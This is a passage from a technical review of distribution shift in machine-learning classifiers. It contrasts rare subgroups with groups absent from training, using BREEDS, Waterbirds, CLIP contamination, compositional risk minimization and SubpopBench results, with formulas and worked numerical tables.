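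Pretraining appears to improve accuracy far more when the pretraining data include the test subtypes. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on two BREEDS tasks. The network had been pretrained with MoCo-v2, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Their theory assumes that the pretraining data contain inputs from both the training and test distributions. The table compares their results with those of the network without pretraining.

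| ResNet-50 | Living-17, seen → unseen | Entity-30, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining (Santurkar and colleagues) | 92.4% → 58.2% | 89.3% → 51.2% |
| Pretrained, all layers retrained (Kumar and colleagues) | 97.1% → 77.8% | 93.6% → 60.7% |
| Pretrained, only last layer trained (Kumar and colleagues) | 96.5% → 82.2% | 90.6% → 63.2% |

On Living-17, pretraining reduced the gap from 34 points to between 14 and 19. In Su and colleagues' experiment, which excluded the test subtypes from pretraining, the gap fell by only about 2 points. The contrast suggests that exposure to the subtypes during pretraining helps, but it doesn't measure how much, because the two studies used different datasets and pretraining methods. A clean test would pretrain two networks in the same way but remove the target subtypes from one network's data.

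The quality of the features also matters. With a weaker network from MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the method, accuracy on unseen kinds in Living-17 was 71% after retraining all layers and 66% after training only the last. On Entity-30, the gap was still at least 27 points even with the better features.

### Networks trained on the web

The question is harder for CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without task-specific training by comparing it with the name of each class. *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on BREEDS in two ways. The first test gave it the superclass names. The second gave it the names of the actual subtypes, converted the predicted subtype into the matching superclass, and used CLIP's superclass probabilities to adjust the result.

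| Task | Superclass names | Subtype names |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Non-living-26 | 79.8% | 90.7% |
| Entity-13 | 77.5% | 92.6% |
| Entity-30 | 70.3% | 88.9% |

CLIP's 91.1% on Living-17 can't be compared with the 58.2% that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached on unseen animals, because Novack and colleagues averaged CLIP's results over the source and target subtypes. CLIP also never trained on the source half, so the benchmark's division into seen and unseen kinds doesn't match what CLIP saw in training.

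The second column is evidence that CLIP had already learned many of the subtypes, because subtype names can only help if a network has learned to connect pictures with those names. On Entity-30, the names raised accuracy by almost 19 points. Much of CLIP's difficulty with that task was therefore in applying the benchmark's broad categories, which include knee pads under "footwear", rather than in recognising the objects.

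More recent work also uses BREEDS to test adapted versions of CLIP. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) adapted CLIP with 4, 8 or 16 labelled pictures per class and included Living-17 and Entity-30 among their five benchmarks. They describe CLIP's pretraining data as having no overlap with the ImageNet datasets. Even if no image files overlap, the pretraining data may still include the same kinds of object.

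Wang and colleagues' method shows how common the withheld kinds are on the web. For each ImageNet class, they searched the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and retrieved about 500 pictures for training, or fewer if the collection didn't have enough. OpenAI used a different collection from the same sort of source. Wang and colleagues reused their retrieved pictures for Living-17 and Entity-30. If the reused set covers the target subtypes, the adapted model trains on labelled examples of the kinds that BREEDS meant to withhold.

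Other robustness tests have the same difficulty. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on the web, where blurred pictures and compression artefacts are common. Recent models score near the top on older robustness tests, but it is unclear whether they generalize better or were just trained on the distortions. The team designed six distortions that should be unfamiliar even to these models.

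Tests on unfamiliar image styles have this problem too. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) points to "domain contamination" in CC12M, a large set of captioned web images that contains many sketches and clipart. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that such contamination could account for CLIP's apparent ability to handle new domains. For novelty detection, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that the supposedly new test categories are often common objects that appeared in CLIP's pretraining data.

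Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch when they compared generative classifiers with ordinary ones, to rule out differences in pretraining data as an explanation for their results. Training from scratch also keeps the meaning of "unseen" clear, but it excludes the large pretrained models that many people now use. Su and colleagues leave open whether those models show the same overconfidence.

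Another way is to search the pretraining data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP only on combinations of concepts that are absent from the pretraining data but occur in real benchmarks. For BREEDS, this would mean searching the captions for each subtype and keeping only the subtypes without a match. The search by Wang and colleagues suggests that few would remain. Even a subtype without a match might not be new, since a picture of a papillon can have a caption that just says "my dog".

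## Rare groups, absent groups and how the groups are drawn

A training set may contain no Dalmatians even if the training distribution includes them. The definitions by Koh and colleagues depend on which groups have a probability above zero in that distribution, but a developer has only a finite sample from it. The definitions also depend on how someone groups the data, and there are many ways to group the same photographs.

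### Rare in the distribution, absent from the sample

Suppose a group makes up a share p of the training distribution, and a developer draws n examples independently. The chance that none of them comes from the group is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose many developers each collect 1,000 dog photographs from a source where one dog in a thousand is a Dalmatian. About 37% of them (0.999^1000) will have no Dalmatian, another 37% will have exactly one, and 26% will have more. If every dog in the test is a Dalmatian, all these developers face a frequency shift by the formal definition, because the share of Dalmatians in the training distribution is above zero. But those without a Dalmatian have to train a classifier with no examples of the kind of dog it will be tested on, which is the problem that BREEDS poses.

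A sample with no members of a group doesn't show that the group's share is zero, either. If the share were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would miss the group about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, finding none rules out only shares above about 0.3%. To tell a rare breed from an absent one, the developer has to know where the photographs came from. A show for poodles and terriers excludes Dalmatians, so photographs taken there will have none, but a collection from the web may lack them by chance.

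When a distribution has many rare groups, a sample will almost certainly miss some of them. If 100 breeds each make up 0.1% of a distribution, a sample of 1,000 would miss about 37 of them on average. The image dataset NICO++ has 360 groups, one for each combination of 60 classes and six attribute values. *Change is Hard* reports that the dataset's 62,657 training images include 811 from the largest group and none from the smallest.

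If every test group has a nonzero share of the training data, each group gets a finite weight for reweighting, but the weights may be useless. Suppose Dalmatians make up 0.1% of the training dogs and a classifier gets 40% of Dalmatians wrong. A developer wants to estimate its error rate on the all-Dalmatian test from 1,000 held-out training dogs. Each Dalmatian gets a weight of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, so each misclassified Dalmatian adds 100 percentage points to the estimate. About 67% of such samples contain no misclassified Dalmatian and give an error rate of 0%. Another 27% give 100%, and the remaining 6% give 200% or more. The average over all samples is 40%, but no single sample gives an estimate close to 40%. With 100,000 held-out dogs, the standard error would be about 6 points. In practice, the expected number of examples from the group, n · p, matters more than whether p is exactly zero.

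*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes unseen data shift as a special case of low-data drift. Low-data drift occurs when some value of an attribute is much rarer in training than in the test, and it becomes unseen data shift when that value's training probability is zero. The paper's low-data experiments keep all the images with common attribute values and vary the number N of images with rare ones, so an unseen value corresponds to N = 0.

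### The same data under different groupings

Counting the examples in each group requires a list of groups. Let c be a coarse group, such as dogs, that consists of finer groups d, such as breeds. Its proportion and its internal distribution are

q(c) = Σ_{d in c} q(d)

P_c = Σ_{d in c} [q(d) / q(c)] · P_d

The second line shows that the distribution inside a coarse group depends on the proportions of the finer groups within it. If the mix of breeds changes, P_dog generally changes too, even if poodles and terriers each look the same as before.

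Take the test in which Dalmatians replace all the poodles and terriers, while cats remain half of the photographs. With "dog" and "cat" as the groups,

q_train(dog) = q_test(dog) = ½

P_dog in training = 0.95 · P_poodle + 0.05 · P_terrier

P_dog in the test = P_Dalmatian

The distribution inside one group has been replaced, while the groups and their proportions are the same. If the groups are breeds instead, q_train(Dalmatian) = 0 and q_test(Dalmatian) = ½, so the same photographs contain an unseen group. Other groupings give different results. The third row below assumes that the training poodles were all large and the terriers all small.

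| Groups | Do the proportions change? | Does the test contain an unseen group? | Is each group the same inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, cats | No | No | No |
| Breeds, cats | Yes | Yes, Dalmatians | Yes |
| Large dogs, small dogs, cats | Yes | No | No |
| Single photographs | Yes | Yes, each Dalmatian picture | Yes |

Grouping by size is the most misleading choice, because the weights look exactly like those of a frequency shift. Every test group occurs in training, and the proportions differ. But the large dogs in training were poodles and those in the test are Dalmatians, so P_d changes for large dogs, while a frequency shift requires every P_d to stay fixed.

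A coarse grouping can also hide a frequency shift. In the earlier example, when terriers rise from 5% to 50% of the dogs, the groups "dog" and "cat" keep their proportions, but accuracy on dogs falls by 12.6 points. Accuracy on other mixes of dogs can therefore be lower than the accuracy measured on the training mix.

Both names therefore describe a pair of distributions and a chosen way of dividing them into groups. *Change is Hard* makes the choice explicit with a function h that assigns a group to each combination of attribute and label. It warns that different choices lead to "vastly different problem settings". Grouping by attribute and label together leads to research on misleading correlations, grouping by label alone to research on class imbalance, and grouping by an attribute such as demographic membership to research on fairness.

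Suppose, for simplicity, that only finitely many photographs are possible. If some test photograph has zero probability in training, no partition can turn the change into a frequency shift. A frequency shift would require the photograph to belong to a group with positive weight in training and a fixed P_d that gives the photograph positive probability. The photograph would then have positive probability in training, which contradicts the assumption.

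Conversely, if every labeled photograph that could appear in the test has some probability in training, then treating each one as its own group turns any change into a frequency shift. That partition is useless in practice, because no group has other pictures to estimate its error rate from. A useful partition needs groups large enough to supply many examples, but narrow enough that the mix of photographs within each group stays the same between training and test.

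### Familiar parts in a new combination

A group can also be missing from training when each of its ingredients is there. Suppose a training set has waterbirds over water and landbirds over both backgrounds, but no waterbirds over land. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call a test on such a group a compositional shift. They write z for the combination of label and attributes, and set two conditions:

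- The distribution of inputs given z is the same in training and test, for every combination that one can form from values seen in training.
- The test contains at least one combination that is absent from training, but no individual value that is absent from training.

The first condition extends the premise of fixed groups to groups without training data. No one can check the condition for these groups by comparing training pictures with test pictures, so it is an assumption about how pictures of them would arise.

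Whether the second condition excludes the Dalmatians again depends on the attributes chosen to describe the data. If "breed" is one of them, the Dalmatians are excluded, because the value "Dalmatian" never occurs in training. If the attributes are coat length, pattern and size, a Dalmatian might count as a new combination of familiar values, with a short coat seen on a terrier and spots seen on a cat.

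Researchers have adapted standard benchmarks to study missing combinations. Mahajan and colleagues remove one group at a time from the training and validation data and leave the test data unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses the 1,387 blond men who form the rare group in CelebA's training set as an unlabelled target domain. The other 161,383 portraits serve as labelled training data, so the rare group now has no labelled examples.

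*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) goes further and makes the correlation between label and attribute complete. For Waterbirds, only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land remain. Whether one or two of the four combinations are missing makes a large difference, as the theory of Mahajan and colleagues shows. They assume that

p(x | y, a) = exp(−E_1(x, y) − E_2(x, a)) / Z(y, a)

where y is the bird, a is the background, and each "energy" E is low when the picture fits that value well. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this assumption, three groups determine the fourth:

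log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | waterbird, water) + log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + constant

The last two log terms give the difference between land and water backgrounds, as learned from landbirds. Adding that difference to the log term for waterbirds over water gives the term for waterbirds over land. If both minority groups are missing, this sum can't be computed, and a classifier that relies on the bird fits the training data as well as one that relies on the background.

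Mahajan and colleagues prove that their method can recover every combination that such sums reach when the weights add up to one, and that the guarantee cannot extend further. They also show that, with m attributes of d values each, 2c(md + d log d) random draws are enough to cover all d^m combinations with probability above 1 − 1/c, if d is large enough. For five attributes with ten values each and c = 10, the formula gives about 1,460 draws for 100,000 combinations.

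The additive form is plausible for Waterbirds because its designers pasted birds onto separate backgrounds. It is less certain for natural photographs, where a bird's appearance can depend on its background. Water may hide a duck's legs, for example, and images of landbirds over water may not show how a duck looks there.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with all groups in training, then its average over versions of the training data that each lack one group. Compositional risk minimization (CRM), the method of Mahajan and colleagues, trains a classifier in the additive form to predict both label and attribute, then calculates the adjustment needed for the missing combination.

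| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% → 43.0% | 87.3% → 42.3% | 86.0% → 78.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% → 39.0% | 91.0% → 67.8% | 89.0% → 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 68.0% → 7.5% | 57.0% → 34.3% | 74.7% → 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% → 55.9% | 64.7% → 61.6% | 70.0% → 67.9% |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO lost its entire advantage over ordinary training. It works by giving more weight to the training group with the highest loss, and it can't give weight to a group without examples. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so a few dozen examples may matter a lot. But the averages include versions that lack one of the larger groups, so the 45-point drop doesn't measure the effect of those 56 images.

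The team also tested whether adjusting for the new proportions is enough. On Waterbirds, a version of CRM that made this adjustment but did not calculate the extra term for the missing combination reached 55.7%, compared with 78.7% for the full method. Knowing how common the missing group will be is therefore a poor substitute for information about what it looks like.

That information can also come from unlabelled pictures. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, study a training set without waterbirds over water, with unlabelled target pictures whose backgrounds are known. If w is the share of waterbirds among the target pictures with a water background, then

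p_target(x | water) = (1 − w) · p(x | landbird, water) + w · p(x | waterbird, water)

The left side comes from the unlabelled target data, and the landbird term comes from the training data. Given w, subtracting the landbird term leaves the distribution of the missing group. Ying and colleagues estimate the proportions by finding the values that make the distributions match best. Like Mahajan and colleagues, they assume that each combination looks the same in both datasets, but they don't need the additive form.

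### What happens when a probability reaches zero

*Change is Hard* offers a formal framework for both rare and absent groups. It divides an input x into core features, such as the shape of a bird, and attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The first factor measures how strongly the core features point to the label, and the framework assumes that it stays the same. The second measures how much the attribute adds to that evidence, and the third is the frequency of the class. Skews in the second and third factors define four basic types of shift:

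| Type | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is much more common with one label than overall | The attribute is equally common with and without that label |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute is much more common than another | Both are equally common |
| Class imbalance | One class is much more common than another | Both are equally common |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute has probability zero | It has a probability above zero |

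For the first three types, the formula shows the direction of a classifier's bias. If 95% of waterbirds appear over water, for example, a water background raises the predicted probability of "waterbird". In the fourth type, an attribute never occurs in training, so P(a | y, x_core) and P(a | x_core) are both zero and their ratio is undefined. The framework can describe this type, but its formula does not predict what the classifier will do.

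The result can be different when a combination, such as waterbirds on land, is missing from the training distribution. If the core features alone leave some doubt about the label, the probability of a land background given "waterbird" is zero, but its overall probability is not. This makes the second factor zero, so a classifier that fits the training distribution perfectly rules out "waterbird" whenever the background is land.

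*Change is Hard* describes attribute generalization as the case where an attribute is entirely missing from training. Its formal condition, however, sets the probability of the attribute *given the label* to zero, so a missing combination of attribute and label can also satisfy it. For example, *Change is Hard* lists the NICO++ dataset under attribute generalization, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, whereas Mahajan and colleagues treat its missing groups as new combinations of familiar values.

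In the framework of Wiles and colleagues, a missing combination of attribute values is more naturally an extreme correlation. They treat the label as one attribute among several and assume that the images for a given list of attribute values look the same everywhere, so unseen data shift requires a value that is missing altogether. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) adopts their categories and illustrates spurious correlation with training data that contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. These data include squares and blue shapes, but no blue squares.

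Neither framework fits BREEDS naturally. Wiles and colleagues use a test distribution in which every combination of attribute values is equally likely. That works for shape and colour but not for species and breed, because no cat is a Dalmatian. *Change is Hard* describes attributes as not specific to a label, but a breed determines the label. This is a reason to distinguish new subtypes from new backgrounds, even though both have a training probability of zero.

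### A worst-group objective without data

*Change is Hard* has the same objective as Group DRO, which is to minimize risk on the worst group. This is equivalent to minimizing risk on the worst mixture of groups, even if one of the groups has no training data, but the training data then provide no estimate of that group's risk.

Suppose a classifier gets 4% of poodles and 40% of terriers wrong, and the list of groups also includes Dalmatians, which are absent from the data. The worst-group error is somewhere between 40% and 100%. Training can reduce the highest error on the seen groups, but that error is only a lower limit on the true worst-group error, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a new classifier reduces the error on terriers to 15% by relying on wiry coats, while its error on Dalmatians rises from 45% to 60%, the measured worst-group error falls by 25 points even though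 the true one rises by 15.

Leaving Dalmatians off the list makes the objective measurable again, but it no longer covers them. The alternatives are to collect examples or to make an assumption. Mahajan and colleagues assume an additive form, which lets them recover the missing terms in their compositional risk. For a classifier f, this risk is Σ_z q(z) · R(f | z), where the test weights q can be positive for combinations absent from training.

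A developer who had labelled validation data from an absent group could also measure the group's risk and use the data to choose between models. The standard validation set of NICO++ contains the groups that are missing from its training set. Mahajan and colleagues removed these groups from the validation set so that information about the supposedly unseen combinations would not affect the choice of model.

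Rudner and colleagues follow the taxonomy of *Change is Hard* but list only three types of shift, leaving out attribute generalization. Their goal of maximizing worst-group accuracy suits those three well, since every group can have training examples.

### Measuring overlap and pairing groups

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, classify shifts by whether training and test share the same feature values. Let z be a feature that does not itself cause the label, with density p in training and q in the test. They put the values that occur in only one of the two datasets into a set S and those that occur in both into a set T. Two numbers then measure the shift:

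D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Diversity shift, D_div, measures how much probability lies on values that the datasets do not share. Correlation shift, D_cor, measures how much the relation between shared values and labels changes between datasets. Both range from 0 to 1, and their definitions assume that class proportions stay the same.

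Simple versions of the running examples show where the border falls under the formulas. In the first three rows, the feature is the breed, with all cats counted as one breed. In the last two, it is the background. Each class makes up half of the data.

| Change from training to test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terriers rise from 5% to 50% of the dogs | 0 | 0 |
| Dalmatians replace all other dogs | 0.50 | 0 |
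| The same, but 0.1% of all training images showed Dalmatians | 0.25 | 0 |
| Background matches the bird in 95% of images, then 50% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Background matches the bird in all images, then 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

The terrier shift lowers accuracy on dogs, but both measures are zero because both breeds occur in both datasets and a terrier is always a dog. Correlation shift therefore covers only the frequency shifts that change how a feature relates to the label.

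In the Dalmatian rows, going from no Dalmatians to one per thousand training images halves the diversity shift, although a small sample might not contain any. For backgrounds, by contrast, removing the last 5% of mismatched images raises the correlation shift only from 0.45 to 0.50, but it removes every example that could show whether the bird or the background determines the label.

In practice, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, rather than working from a list of breeds. They estimate the density of the network's internal features in each set and assign a value to S if the product of the two densities is close to zero. Whether a rare value counts as absent therefore depends on a threshold. They consider their two categories very similar to the three of Wiles and colleagues. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026) still uses the distinction between diversity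 and correlation shift.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, pair each part T_i of the test data with a part S_i of the training data. The two parts must have the same label, but they need not contain the same kinds of example. In one illustration, taken from earlier work, a vehicle class changes from 50% cars and 50% motorcycles to 10% cars and 90% motorcycles. Another pairs "Poodles eating dog food" with "Labradors eating meat". They therefore use "subpopulation shift" for both new proportions and unseen kinds. Kimura and Hino pair the sets in the same way, but require the two parts of at least one pair to have different probabilities. Cai and colleagues require only that no test part be more than r times as probable as its paired training part.

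Their method starts from a teacher, a classifier trained on labelled source data. It then looks for a classifier that agrees with the teacher on the source and gives stable answers when small changes, such as crops or shifts in colour, alter a picture. Under one version of their assumptions, the error on the test distribution is at most

max((c + 1) / (c − 1), 3) · 8rμ / γ

γ is the margin by which the teacher favours the right label on each source part, and μ limits how often small changes to a picture alter its true label. The number c describes how well the parts of a pair connect. Any set of pictures that makes up at most half of a pair must have a neighbourhood that is at least c times as large or covers the whole pair.

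The two kinds of shift affect the bound differently. For the vehicles, r is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. With μ = 0.1%, γ = 0.5 and c = 1.5, the error is at most 14.4%. If the Dalmatians form a pair with all the training dogs, r is 1, so the proportions cause no difficulty. But the guarantee also requires that small changes to the pictures connect Dalmatians to poodles and terriers. Without those connections, the training dogs are exactly half of the pair and have no neighbours outside that half, so the condition on c fails.

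The method also needs unlabelled test pictures to make this connection, so a developer who has no pictures of Dalmatians can't use it, even if the connection exists.

Jaeger and colleagues use "sub-class shift" to cover both new breeds and new hospitals. This suits their aim of detecting wrong answers one input at a time, but the category does not obviously include frequency shifts. A photograph of a terrier looks the same whether terriers make up 5% or 50% of the test set, so inspecting a single picture could not reveal the change.

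### One umbrella term or separate names

The best argument for a single term is that developers often don't know which problem they have. A group may be missing from their sample by chance, and a category that looks uniform may contain kinds that no one listed. Real datasets also combine the two shifts, as FMoW does with known regions and unseen years. A common notation can describe such mixtures, and the bound by Cai and colleagues shows that one theorem can cover both shifts.

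A developer can measure the error rate on a rare group if there are enough examples, but estimating it for an absent group requires an assumption or data from elsewhere. A reader can't tell from the phrase "robust to subpopulation shift" whether a researcher tested rare groups or absent ones.

More detailed categories alone do not remove the ambiguity. If waterbirds appear over land only at test time, the shift is compositional under Mahajan and colleagues' definition. It also meets the formal condition for attribute generalization in *Change is Hard*, but counts as a correlation shift under Ye and colleagues' formula.

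An umbrella term is reasonable for a field of research but too vague to describe a result. Researchers reporting a result also need to list the groups and give the number of training examples from each test group. For example, "breeds, with no Dalmatians among 1,000 training dogs" is more informative than the name of either kind of shift. If the researchers also know and report whether the source excluded Dalmatians or the sample missed them by chance, readers can tell whether collecting more data from the same source would help.

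## Whether a remedy for one shift helps with the other

The standard remedies for frequency shift give a rare group more influence on the classifier, so they cannot act directly on a group with no training examples. They could still help indirectly. If giving more influence to a few images of waterbirds over land makes a classifier stop relying on backgrounds, the classifier might also do better on birds of an unfamiliar species.

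### Reweighting, Group DRO and last-layer retraining

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images. The largest group (landbirds over land) has 3,498 of them, and the smallest (waterbirds over land) has 56. In ordinary training every image counts equally, so the largest group has about 62 times as much influence as the smallest.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a number that depends on its group. To give four groups equal influence, that number is 4,795 / (4 × group size), which is 0.34 for the largest group and 21.4 for the smallest. Resampling changes how often each image appears and leaves its loss unchanged. The training program picks one of the four groups with equal probability, then picks an image from it. Over 4,795 draws, each of the 56 images in the smallest group appears about 21 times.

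Reweighting and resampling produce the same gradient on average, but reweighting takes occasional very large steps, while resampling takes many small ones. A developer who knows only the class labels can balance the classes instead. That makes waterbirds as influential as landbirds, but 95% of the waterbirds are still shown over water.

Group DRO sets the weights during training:

1. Give every group the same weight.
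2. Draw a batch of examples and compute the average loss of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

η controls how fast the weights move. If η is 0.01 and two groups have constant losses of 0.1 and 2.0, their weights go from 50/50 to 13/87 in 100 steps. Weight moves to the group with the higher loss, even if that group is large. Because weights have little effect once a network fits every training example, Sagawa and colleagues combined Group DRO with strong regularization, such as heavily penalizing large parameters or stopping training early.

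Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of a trained network, using balanced held-out images. It works if the network has already learned to recognise the birds and the last layer merely gives too much weight to the background. The last layer has few parameters, so a small balanced set can be enough to refit it.

### How much balance is needed

A simplified model that Pan and colleagues extended from earlier work shows why balancing helps. Each image has two features, one for the bird and one for the background. Each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the type of bird or background, and m measures how far apart the two centres are. A linear classifier adds the features together, giving the background τ times the weight of the bird. If both classes are equally common and the misleading correlation is equally strong in each, the group accuracies are

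matching background: Φ((m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

mismatched background: Φ((m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the τ with the highest accuracy on the training mix. With m₁ = m₂ = 2, the values in the paper, the formulas give these results:

| Training images with a matching background | τ | Accuracy, matching | Accuracy, mismatched | Average of the two |
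|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 64% | 0.10 | 93.9% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| 95% | 0.55 | 97.3% | 70.9% | 84.1% |

In balanced data, the background carries no information about the label, so the best classifier ignores it. At 64%, the best classifier gives it a little weight, and the average accuracy hardly changes.

Pan and colleagues evaluated 117,649 training mixes in this model, always on balanced test data. Full balance gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, and the best tenth of the mixes all reached at least 91.8%. Many unbalanced mixes also matched or exceeded the balanced one in experiments on versions of Waterbirds. A developer may therefore be able to stop well short of full balance, which matters when examples of the rare group are expensive. However, the average understates the loss on the mismatched images. In the 64% row, average accuracy is only 0.3 points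 lower than at full balance, but accuracy on those images is 2.4 points lower.

The team also derived the change in proportions that raises average accuracy fastest from a given starting point. This change often differs from moving directly toward balanced proportions, so it can guide which examples to collect next. These results apply to combinations of features that the model already describes. A new species might lie anywhere in the feature space, and the proportions of the known groups don't indicate where.

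### SubpopBench

*Change is Hard* includes both kinds of shift in its benchmark, SubpopBench. The researchers tried 16 random settings for each training method, selected the best on validation data, and repeated that setting with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models across 20 methods and 12 datasets. Most of the datasets, including four of medical records or chest X-rays, have known groups in skewed proportions. NICO++, Living-17 and ImageNetBG, which has new backgrounds, test attributes or combinations that are missing from training.

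The main results assume that nobody knows the groups in the training or validation data. Methods that need groups then use the classes, so "Group DRO" in those results balances landbirds against waterbirds and ignores the background. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changes when the groups are known:

| Method | Waterbirds, unknown → known | CelebA, unknown → known | CivilComments, unknown → known |
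|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% → 69.1% | 57.6% → 62.6% | 63.2% → 63.7% |
| Reweighting | 71.9% → 86.9% | 69.6% → 89.7% | 59.3% → 72.5% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 78.6% | 68.3% → 89.0% | 61.5% → 70.6% |
| DFR | 89.0% → 91.0% | 73.7% → 90.4% | 64.4% → 69.6% |

The second figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose those models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. This is also why ERM, which never uses groups in training, improves on CelebA.

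Group labels barely help DFR on Waterbirds but add almost 17 points on CelebA. The validation sets probably explain the difference. The Waterbirds set lacks the skew of the training data, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The CelebA set has few blond men, so most of the blond portraits are still of women after the classes are balanced.

To find out which part of the network benefits from balancing, the team trained the features and the final classifier separately, with and without balanced data. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training, averaged over the datasets of each type:

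| Type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Balancing the classifier helped with two types of frequency shift but not with a third, attribute imbalance, so a remedy for one frequency shift may not help with another. Neither form of balancing helped with unseen attributes.

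The sizes of the averages are less certain than their signs. For ordinary training on MIMICNotes, a set of clinical notes, the main table lists a score of 80.4%, while the appendix lists a worst-group accuracy of 24.2%. The corresponding figures for CXRMultisite, a set of X-rays, are 50.1% and 0.0%. Any average that includes these datasets depends on which figures the team used.

Gains in worst-group accuracy can also come with losses on other measures. On the CheXpert X-rays, Group DRO with classes as groups raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.2%. The lowest per-class precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) fell from 42.3% to 28.6%.

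Choosing a better moment to stop training also helped. Without group labels, stopping when validation accuracy on the least accurate class peaked left worst-group accuracy an average of 2.4 points below the best possible choice. Stopping when overall accuracy peaked left it 10.2 points below.

### What the Living-17 scores measure

Living-17 is the only BREEDS task in SubpopBench, and its scores are easy to misread. The main table gives 27.7% for ordinary training and 33.1% for the best method, in a table that mostly contains worst-group accuracies. According to the appendix, these two figures are average accuracies:

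| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Reweighting | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| DFR | 26.3% | 6.0% |
| Group DRO | 31.1% | 6.0% |
| Resampling | 31.4% | 6.7% |
| Classifier retraining with class weights | 33.1% | 9.3% |

The dataset has no attributes, so each of the 17 animal classes counts as a group. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time, which is about the accuracy of ordinary training on its worst class. The test set has 100 pictures per class, so the best method's advantage on the worst class is only three or four more pictures classified correctly.

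Reweighting scored exactly the same as ERM because the classes are equally large, so every example gets a weight of one and training is unchanged. The same happened on ImageNetBG, where both scored 76.8%. Because these two datasets were designed with equal class sizes, their results don't measure how well reweighting handles new kinds.

Breed labels would not have helped reweighting either. The training and validation sets together contain 44,200 pictures, an average of 1,300 for each of the 34 seen subtypes. ImageNet has at most 1,300 pictures for any of its standard classes, so the seen subtypes appear to be equally common as well.

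Balancing cannot explain the best method's gain of 5.4 points in average accuracy, since there was nothing to balance. The method trains the network, then freezes the features and retrains the classifier. The retraining may have helped for some other reason.

Unlike the networks for the other photograph datasets, the Living-17 network started from random parameters. That keeps the test breeds unseen, but the network was poorly trained. It reached 27.7% on unseen animals, about half the 58.2% that ResNet-50 reached in the original BREEDS experiments. SubpopBench trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 to 100 passes through the data, and its description of the image processing mentions only resizing and a central crop. Random crops and flips, a common way to vary the training pictures, could have improved accuracy. The results are weak evidence about how the remedies would affect a well-trained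 network.

### Interventions in the BREEDS experiments

Santurkar and colleagues tested remedies on better-trained networks. The remedies aim to make a network rely less on fragile details of the pictures, and they require no information about groups. Adversarial training makes the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's loss, and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Another method adds random noise to the pictures. A third repaints them in the style of various artworks, which removes much of the original texture and leaves shape as the better clue.

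The gains on unseen subtypes were a few percentage points at most, which is small compared with typical losses of more than 30%. Still, they show that a network can become somewhat better at recognising new kinds without seeing examples of them.

The team then froze the features and refitted the last layer on labelled pictures of the target subtypes, which recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. The network had therefore learned many features useful for the new subtypes, but its last layer had combined them in a way that suited the old ones. The remaining loss suggests that some useful features were missing.

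The procedure in the BREEDS experiment looks almost the same as DFR, but it uses different data. For Waterbirds, DFR needs more pictures of waterbirds over land, a group that already occurs in the training data, whereas the BREEDS experiment needs labelled pictures of papillons and Great Pyrenees, breeds that were supposed to be kept out of training.

### Which layers to retrain

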